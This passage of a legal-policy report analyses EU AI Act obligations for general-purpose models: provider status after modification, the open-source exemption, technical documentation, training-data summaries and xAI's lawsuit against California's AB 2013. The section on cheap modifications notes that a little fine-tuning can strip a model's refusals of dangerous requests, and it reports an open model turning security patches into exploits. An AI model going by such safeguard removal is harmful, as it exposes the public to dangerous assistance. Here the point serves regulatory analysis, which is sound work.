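Now suppose that the company trains Nemotron on only 2 billion tokens. It is not a provider under the one-third rule, and neither the Act nor the Guidelines makes clear who is responsible for the change. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider, even though that provider had no part in the modification. The firm sees an exception if the company puts the modified model on the market under its own name, as the Lyon company does. That exception comes from the Commission's general guide to EU product law and is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. The Commission is unlikely to treat every company that rebrands a lightly adapted model as a provider.

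Orrick advises original providers to protect themselves by contract, for instance with audit rights, a duty to report modifications and compensation for any fines. This could work between OpenAI and a business customer. But NVIDIA does not know everyone who has downloaded Nemotron, and if it made them all accept audits and restrictions, it could lose the open-source exemption. It could hardly keep its documentation up to date for changes it never hears about. Probably nobody will document small modifications, even those that introduce a new bias. Orrick recognises that this could defeat the purpose of the transparency rules.

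The company will still have to meet the high-risk requirements for its screening tool from December 2027, however little it changes the model. A customer that repurposed a general chatbot to rank job applicants would also acquire duties of this kind, because Article 25 would make it the provider of a high-risk system. An employer that only buys licences for its staff to use an existing model has no duties under Chapter V and, according to the European Commission, does not have to check whether the model complies.

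### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some openly released models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from informing downstream providers. Article 54 also exempts them from appointing a representative in the EU. The exemption depends on the licence, what the provider publishes and how it makes money.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the OpenMDW licence and the common software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT are likely to qualify. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means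 for building it into a product.

Many models called "open" fail these conditions. The guide classes Meta's Llama 3-8B as not exempt, for example, but OLMo 2 as exempt. The European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as charging money.

| Term or practice | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer or share their versions on the same terms | Yes |
| Ban on particular uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or rights | Yes, if proportionate and non-discriminatory |
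| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | No |
| Optional paid support or a premium version | Yes |
| Support that users must buy to get access | No |
| Model available only on the provider's own site, with a fee or paid advertising | No |
| Users must hand over personal data | No, unless the provider needs it purely for security |

NVIDIA probably qualifies for the open-source exemption for Nemotron. It earns most of its money from chips, but that should not matter as long as customers do not have to buy chips to obtain or use the model. The Lyon company does not qualify, because it sells its version. If it trained on 8 trillion tokens and gave the result away under Apache 2.0, it would have to provide only a copyright policy and a training-data summary for what it added. As a small exception, the Commission does not treat sales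 between microenterprises as charging money.

Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission reasons that releasing the weights does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained on or whether it respected opt-outs. Nemotron supports this argument. NVIDIA has been unusually open about its data, but the roughly 10 trillion tokens it has published for the whole family may not include everything used to train this model.

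The exemption also means that the Lyon company does not have the right to information from NVIDIA that it had from OpenAI, because, as Freshfields points out, Article 53(1)(b) does not apply to exempt models. For anything beyond the conditions of the exemption, the company depends on what NVIDIA chooses to publish. However, it can examine and test the weights itself, which it could not do with GPT-5.

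Some openly released models fall outside the Act. It does not apply to models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and a release counts as placing on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity. The Hugging Face guide argues that the commercial-activity condition will often exclude hobbyists, and perhaps others who share a model without making money from it. The guide relies partly on a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU product law, under which supplying free software without monetising it is not a commercial activity. The European Commission has said only that an open release can count as placing on the market and that commercial supply can be free of charge. NVIDIA would be unlikely to succeed with the guide's argument, because it is a company releasing a model for other businesses to build on.

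### When the licence excludes the EU

A developer may prefer to keep its model out of Europe. Suppose NVIDIA had released Nemotron only in the United States, and the Lyon company had obtained it through an American subsidiary and built it into the screening tool. Under the Guidelines, the model would enter the EU market when the tool did, and NVIDIA would be the model's provider even though it had never offered the model in Europe.

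NVIDIA could avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU market. The Lyon company would then become the model's provider as soon as it sold the tool, even if it had done no further training, so the one-third rule would be irrelevant. The limit on a modifier's duties would presumably not help either, since the company would answer for the original model as well as its own changes. It would need a training-data summary for 20 trillion tokens that another company had collected, and it would probably breach the licence too. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to do the safety work that the developer had declined to do under EU rules.

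The Commission wants every GPAI model used in the EU to have a provider who must comply. This is reasonable, but the duties may fall on a company that cannot fulfil them. In practice, this discourages European companies from using such models.

A developer might also ban use in the EU but leave the files where Europeans can download them. Under the Guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download on the EU market counts as placing it on the market, but they do not explain whether a ban in the licence changes this. A developer that also blocked European downloads would have a stronger case that it had not placed the model on the EU market. A licence that bans EU use is unlikely to count as free and open-source under the Act anyway, because anyone interested must be able to obtain the model.

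### Cheap modifications and irreversible releases

The one-third rule measures how much training a modifier does, but the danger depends on what the training changes. A developer can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests without teaching it much that is new. Training Nemotron on 10 million tokens of suitable examples would take about six minutes on a single H100 chip at half its peak speed, and would use less than a millionth of the original compute. Legal scholar Hacker and co-authors call the legal implications of modifying models "highly uncertain" and warn of growing risks to individuals and their fundamental rights unless the law becomes clearer.

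Under the Guidelines, compute is only an indication of whether a modifier becomes a provider, and a significant change in the model's systemic risk is enough. The Commission could therefore act against someone who used very little compute to strip the safeguards from a frontier model. However, its summary for companies says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third compute threshold, so a modifier who relied on the summary would have reason to complain.

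For most frontier models, it makes more sense to put this responsibility on the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the provider cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards. The provider can test for these effects before release and has far more resources than most modifiers. Nemotron's provider has no duty to run such tests, because the model is below the systemic-risk tier. Making the modifier a provider would not help much in that case either, since the extra duties would concern documentation and copyright.

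Open release also makes mistakes hard to correct. The Commission can now ask a provider to recall a model from the market. OpenAI could comply by switching off access to GPT-5, but NVIDIA could take down only its own copy of Nemotron, not the copies others had downloaded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example of what such copies may be able to do. In October 2026 the group reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for around $1,000 per attack.

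Open-source developers reply that restrictions also do harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports that more than 30 companies, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that limits on open-weight models would concentrate AI capability in too few hands. NVIDIA has a commercial interest, but the concern is legitimate, since without open-weight models the Lyon company would have to depend on a supplier such as OpenAI. The Hugging Face guide adds that the duties the exemption removes would be redundant or impractical for openly shared models. This is a good argument about documentation, which matters less when anyone can inspect the model, but it does not address the difficulty of recalling a dangerous one.

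The Commission's main answer is to end the exemption at the systemic-risk tier. According to the Hugging Face guide, no openly licensed model was known to be in that tier in August 2025, so the limit had little practical effect. That has probably changed, because Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Providers of open models in this tier must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, but once the weights are public they can't add a safeguard to every copy or withdraw access, so they have to do most of that work before release.

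## Technical documentation: the Code's Model Documentation Form

Article 53(1) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document one set of technical information for regulators, who receive it only on request, and another for downstream providers. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the minimum contents of each set, and the Code's Transparency chapter combines both lists in one Model Documentation Form. The public has no right to see the completed form, and the large commercial developers voluntarily publish little of the information it covers.

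### Who can ask, and how fast

Suppose the Lyon company still uses GPT-5 for its screening tool. Under Article 53(1)(b), OpenAI must give it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties under the Act. The *Model Documentation Form* marks which entries are for such customers, and OpenAI should supply those proactively. If the company asks for more, signatories of the Code have promised to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

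Regulators receive the documentation only on request. The AI Office makes the request, either for itself or for a national authority, and sets the deadline each time. It must state the legal basis and purpose, and it may request only the entries strictly necessary for its task. For instance, a national authority investigating the Lyon company's tool could obtain details of GPT-5 through the AI Office.

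Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories complete the documentation by the time they place a model on the market and update it when the model changes. They keep old versions until ten years after the model's release (August 2035 for GPT-5). A company that has not signed, such as Meta, may use any format but must still cover everything in the two annexes.

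### The fields

Most entries are short. The form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture, 100 on its design and 400 on the training process. Several numbers appear in two versions, and the more precise one is for the AI Office.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, types of input and output, intended uses, acceptable-use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
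| Maximum input and output size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type, provenance and curation of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained the data; checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
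| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

The provider ticks boxes to show where its data came from, such as web crawling, user data or data obtained privately from third parties. It reports energy use in megawatt-hours. If a cloud company has not supplied the necessary figures, the provider may write "N/A" but should say what is missing. *Energy and resource efficiency*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that providers may also estimate energy use from the computing resources they used. The EU has no binding method for measuring energy use yet, although the Commission has consulted on one, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

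Some of the entries withheld from customers would be useful to them. The Lyon company, which sorts job applicants, does not automatically learn what OpenAI did to detect bias in the training data. A company that modifies a closed model does not automatically learn how much compute was used to train the original, although the one-third rule depends on that figure. Both companies could request the information and reasonably argue that they need it to comply with the Act.

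The form also has no field for test results or known limitations. Article 53(1)(a) includes "the results of its evaluation" in the documentation for every model, but Annex XI specifies what to document about them only for models with systemic risk, whose providers cover them in a separate, confidential safety report. A provider of any other model that only completed the form could therefore fail to comply with the Act. It could also fail to give customers enough information to understand the model's limitations, as the Act entitles them to do.

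### A worked example: Apertus

Apertus is an open language model developed by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its model page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-70B-2509*, lists AI Act transparency documentation and a Code of Practice document. Under the open-source exemption, the developers probably didn't have to prepare the documentation that the form covers.

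They have also published a technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which contains most of the facts that belong in the form. The table uses the report and the model page to show what the main entries look like for the larger of the two models. The compute figure comes from the formula in the section on thresholds.

| Field | Entry for Apertus 70B |
|---|---|
| Model dependencies | N/A (trained from scratch) |
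| Architecture | Dense decoder-only Transformer |
| Design | 80 layers, 64 attention heads |
| Input and output | Text, with a context of up to 65,536 tokens |
| Parameters | AI Office: about 7×10^10; others: 50–100 billion |
| Required software | Transformers library, version 4.56.0 or later |
| Data provenance (pre-training) | Publicly available datasets |
| Amount of pre-training data | AI Office: 1.5×10^13 tokens; national authorities: 2×10^13 |
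| Scope of the data | 1,811 languages; about 40% of the data is not in English |
| Curation | Removal of toxic content, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling |
| Training compute | AI Office: about 6.3×10^24 FLOP; national authorities: 10^24 |

The more precise figures let the AI Office apply the same formula and check whether the result matches the compute the provider reported. With only the range and the rounded number of tokens, the calculation gives anything from 6×10^24 to 1.2×10^25, which spans the systemic-risk threshold. This imprecision is tolerable because the AI Office decides which models are in the upper tier.

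Outsiders can check much more about Apertus than the form would allow. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data and intermediate versions of the model, so researchers can test the statement about opt-outs themselves. The developers have since released a newer version, which EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes as one of the world's largest fully open language models.

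### What commercial developers publish

Commercial developers usually publish a model card or system card with each release. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 contain only very brief descriptions of the training data. (The next section covers the separate training-data summary.)

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, allows a broader comparison. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Rishi Bommasani, who co-authored the Index, was also vice-chair of the working group that drafted the Code's Transparency chapter, and several indicators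 correspond closely to fields in the form.

Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored every indicator, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond. These exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it made to take part.

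The average score in the Index was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows the share of indicators that each of five companies met in the areas closest to the form and in two safety areas.

| Area | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) | Mistral (Medium 3) | Average of all 13 |
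|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 31% |
| Data properties | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Model information | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Mitigations | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 37% |

For o3, OpenAI met none of the indicators on compute, data properties or model information, which include the model's size and the amount of training data. It did much better on safety, and was one of only four companies to publish an evaluation of their model's risks at release. The Apertus developers disclosed far more about how they made their model.

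Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are secretive about how they build models because copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data, and because they may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. But IBM met all 34 indicators in this part of the Index, which the researchers take as evidence that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. However, IBM's example is weak evidence of what OpenAI could reveal without helping its competitors. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company with a small model for business customers has fewer secrets worth copying than a company developing frontier models.

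### Has transparency declined?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed, but the scores alone don't establish this because the researchers changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new and the rest were revised, often to make them stricter. The group of companies changed as well, and the four companies new to the Index included the two with the lowest scores.

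Changes at individual companies are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score remained among the highest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, which may be partly due to its absence from the process.

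### Why a low score is not a breach

The Index measures what companies tell the public, whereas Article 53(1)(a) and (b) concern what they record and give to regulators and customers. OpenAI could have complete documentation for o3 and still score zero for compute, and a company that publishes a great deal could still leave out something that Annex XI requires.

Timing also makes it hard to draw legal conclusions from the scores. The scores are for the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the duties began to apply, so any that were on the EU market have a grace period until August 2027. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. IBM and Mistral, both signatories, are near opposite ends of the ranking.

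The Index can show how much the form adds. For example, 10 of the 13 companies published none of the key information on the environmental impact of training, and most did not disclose their training compute. Regulators can now obtain both, at least for newer models.

### Trade secrets and the closed file

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this information from competitors. A rival that knew a model's size, the amount of training data and the total compute could work out how the developer had divided its training budget, and might skip some expensive experiments. The form reduces this risk by giving customers only a range for the size and nothing on compute. Even the AI Office's version is far too general for anyone to rebuild a model from it.

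Article 78 also requires authorities to keep the information confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, secure the information against attack and delete it when they no longer need it. These safeguards answer most of the objection to sharing information with regulators, although leaks remain possible. Fear of copyright claims is a weaker reason for secrecy, since a company's interest in avoiding a lawsuit is not a trade secret.

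The opposite criticism is that the rules protect companies too well. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors", which cannot build trust the way public information does. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. The AI Office sees an entry only when it asks for it, so a provider could keep a file for ten years without any regulator reading it, and outside researchers would have no chance to find any errors in it.

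Publishing the whole form would expose the figures that developers have most reason to protect. The case for withholding the customers' version is much weaker. OpenAI must already offer that information to any company that intends to build on GPT-5, including some competitors. Publishing it would do OpenAI little harm and would let the Lyon company compare several models before choosing a supplier.

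## The public summary of training data: the EU template and xAI's challenge to California's law

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Anyone can read the summary, unlike most of the technical documentation. The largest developers published almost nothing using the official template until the summer of 2026, and their summaries reveal little about where the data came from. California has required a similar but less precise summary since January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging that law in court, although it has published summaries under the European one.

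### What the template requires

Under recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) also mentions researchers, people whose personal data a provider has used, and companies that want to check how diverse a model's training data is before they build on the model.

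| Part of the template | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model and release date; any model it modified; types of data (text, images, audio, video), each with a size range; languages; date of the most recent data |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has licensing agreements, and for which types of data |
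| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages); period of collection; kinds of site; a list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
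| Other sources | A description, for instance of digitised paper archives |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs from text and data mining; how it removed illegal content |

The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a chatbot only looks up when answering a question.

The size ranges are very broad. For text, they are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Apertus, the Swiss open model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, is therefore in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI used twice as much text as Apertus did or ten times as much. Providers also do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

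The Commission requires providers to disclose very little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. This reasoning applies better to a newspaper group that negotiated a deal than to a freelance journalist whose articles the group included, or to an author whose collecting society signed on behalf of its members.

A provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on additional data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before August 2025, which are still in their grace period, providers may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information.

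The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the AI Office does not check whether a provider used a particular book or article, so rightsholders have to pursue that themselves.

### Which datasets and websites providers must name

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used, measured after filtering. At most 33 datasets of each type can therefore be large. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name any dataset with more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200 billion tokens would need only a general description, although it could contain two million books of 100,000 tokens each.

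The template requires providers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

| Domains crawled | Large company lists | Small company lists |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 800 | 400 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

The ranking favours sites with a lot of content, so the list is more useful to a national newspaper than to a photographer with a small website. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain and trained on its content.

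The rule also has a large gap, because many developers rely on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a provider has to name the archive but not the domains in it. A company that used Common Crawl and had no crawler of its own would not have to list any websites.

The gap would matter less if providers named the Common Crawl snapshots they used, because rightsholders could then search those dated versions for their own pages. The template requires a name or identifier and a link for each large dataset, and it gives snapshots of Common Crawl as an example of a dataset, so listing only "Common Crawl" is probably not enough.

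### Two summaries: Apertus and GPT-6 Astra

The Apertus developers published one PDF summary for four versions of their model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the developers filled in every field and marked those that did not apply. Because the developers also released the scripts for rebuilding the training data, a publisher with enough storage and computing power could search that data for its own articles.

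OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model. The summary follows the template's order closely, but several answers are much less specific than the template requires.

| Information required | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets, with links | Common Crawl, with no version or link |
| Licensing agreements: yes or no | "Other", a box that OpenAI added, with a note on "broad partnerships" |
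| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Largest domains crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no domain names |
| Training on conversations with the model | No |
| Training on data from other products | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models used to generate synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |

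Some of this is useful, since a website owner can block GPTBot and ChatGPT users can see that OpenAI may train on their conversations, depending on their settings. But those users could easily think it doesn't, because OpenAI answers "No" to the question about conversations with the model and mentions ChatGPT only under other products. The "No" may be technically correct, since GPT-6 Astra was not yet on the market.

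The crawling dates are puzzling because OpenAI was founded only in 2015. In its separate disclosure for California, the company says it began collecting data around 2018. The earlier date may refer to material that others collected, but the summary contains no explanation.

The clearest failure is the missing list of domain names. The template requires this list and suggests publishing it as a downloadable file, but OpenAI instead describes categories so general that almost any website could fit one.

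### How many companies have published one

Blankvoort and colleagues made the first systematic search for public summaries in January 2026, about five months after the duty took effect. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, for Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but it was not labelled as a summary.

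Google and OpenAI said that month that they were still working to understand the requirements. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests instead that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it.

The dates support this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is from the following day, three days before enforcement began. In July, Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries, had counted only eleven models from seven providers. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August.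 By early December the group had found 80 and graded 64 of them.

The researchers score each summary on up to 242 questions, such as whether it gives the provider's name and contact details. Each answer scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions count more. Each summary then gets one grade for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, which covers how easily readers can find and understand the information. The table shows a selection of results from *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running list.

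| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
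| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness and only 11 received B+ or higher. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have not scored above C for usefulness with any model.

These grades do not establish whether a provider has complied with the law. The researchers treat the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can comply fully and still lose points. In the published study, one researcher scored each summary and a second checked the result with the first, which is less reliable than independent scoring. Outsiders also cannot test whether a closed developer's answers are true. A good grade may mean that the developer had little to disclose. Bria AI received an A for usefulness in the study, but it trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost nothing.

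The specific faults are better evidence than the grades. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the domains it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it. Google had used one document for whole families of models, although the template allows this only if the summaries would be identical. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

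The researchers also list 46 models that they think need a summary but for which they found none. Google has 14 of these, Anthropic six, and OpenAI and IBM four each. The list is preliminary, and some of the models may be similar enough to others to share a summary. Summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, puts its own in a general help page on the AI Act. The researchers have not found a summary for any IBM model, although IBM had the highest score ever in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They also found none from ServiceNow, WRITER or the Italian company Almawave, which all have models on the list.

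In August the researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that compliance with copyright rules was one of the subjects. The AI Accountability Lab notes that the Office is investigating whether companies have met their duty to publish summaries of their training data.

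### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Its author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems. The law has no template but lists 12 topics the summary must cover.

| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
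| Who must publish | Providers of GPAI models | Developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians |
| Older releases | Due by 2 August 2027 | Covered back to 1 January 2022 |
| Sources | Large public datasets and largest crawled domains by name | "Sources or owners of the datasets" |
| Amount of data | Three ranges for each type | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
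| Copyright | How the provider respected opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works or is entirely in the public domain |
| Personal information | Whether the provider trained on user data | Whether the datasets contain personal information |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None in the law itself |

California's law also requires developers to disclose other details, including when they collected and first used the data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and how they cleaned it. The state would probably enforce this duty through its general unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

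AB 2013 covers some companies that the EU rules leave out, because it has no size threshold and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning. If the Lyon company trained Nemotron on 2 billion tokens of recruitment material, it would be far below the EU's one-third limit and would not have to publish anything about that data in Europe. It would probably still have to publish a summary under AB 2013 if it made the modified model publicly available in California.

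The large developers' disclosures are short. OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, under headings such as public material, partnerships and synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that Google has one brief statement for its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google does admit that it may train on copyrighted works and consumer information. But neither company's statement would help an author find out whether a particular book was in the training data, and a consumer probably could not use them to choose between two chatbots.

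### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

xAI argues that California's law takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public, so in the company's view compulsory disclosure takes the property away entirely. xAI also argues that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by compelling the company to describe how it builds its chatbot Grok.

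The outcome of the speech claim may depend on how strictly the courts review the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
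- Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about advertising by lawyers, the state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. On the property claim, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land.

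The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. A consumer might, for example, want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence models' output by exposing supposed bias in their training data. The judge found nothing in the law to support this, since the language about bias came from a trade union federation that backed the bill.

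The judge chose intermediate scrutiny over the more lenient *Zauderer* test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he also finds that xAI has "a distinct possibility of prevailing", because further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands more than it needs to.

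xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. Bonta maintains that the law requires factual product information, which he calls "classic commercial speech" in the filing summarised in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state adds that xAI still has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

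California's law has a weakness in that it leaves the required level of detail unclear. Its 12 topics are a minimum, and "sources" could mean anything from "the public internet" to a full list of websites. xAI's fear of losing trade secrets is hard to believe at the level of detail that companies currently publish. It has already published a Californian disclosure and completed the EU template, which is more demanding on paper. Its objection would be much stronger if California began to require detailed lists.

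The ruling could affect other laws that require AI companies to publish information, including those on safety. In its brief supporting California, the Knight Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require companies to give the public accurate information about products (Knight Institute's web page *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Sokhansanj and Arnold expect laws that require facts to be easier to defend than those that require judgments, such as an assessment of bias. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Listing datasets is much more neutral, which helps California's case.

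### How much detail would be enough?

The lack of detail can decide a rightsholder's case. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. A list of crawled domains could show whether Google had scraped the publisher's sites, though it would not prove that Google had used a particular article.

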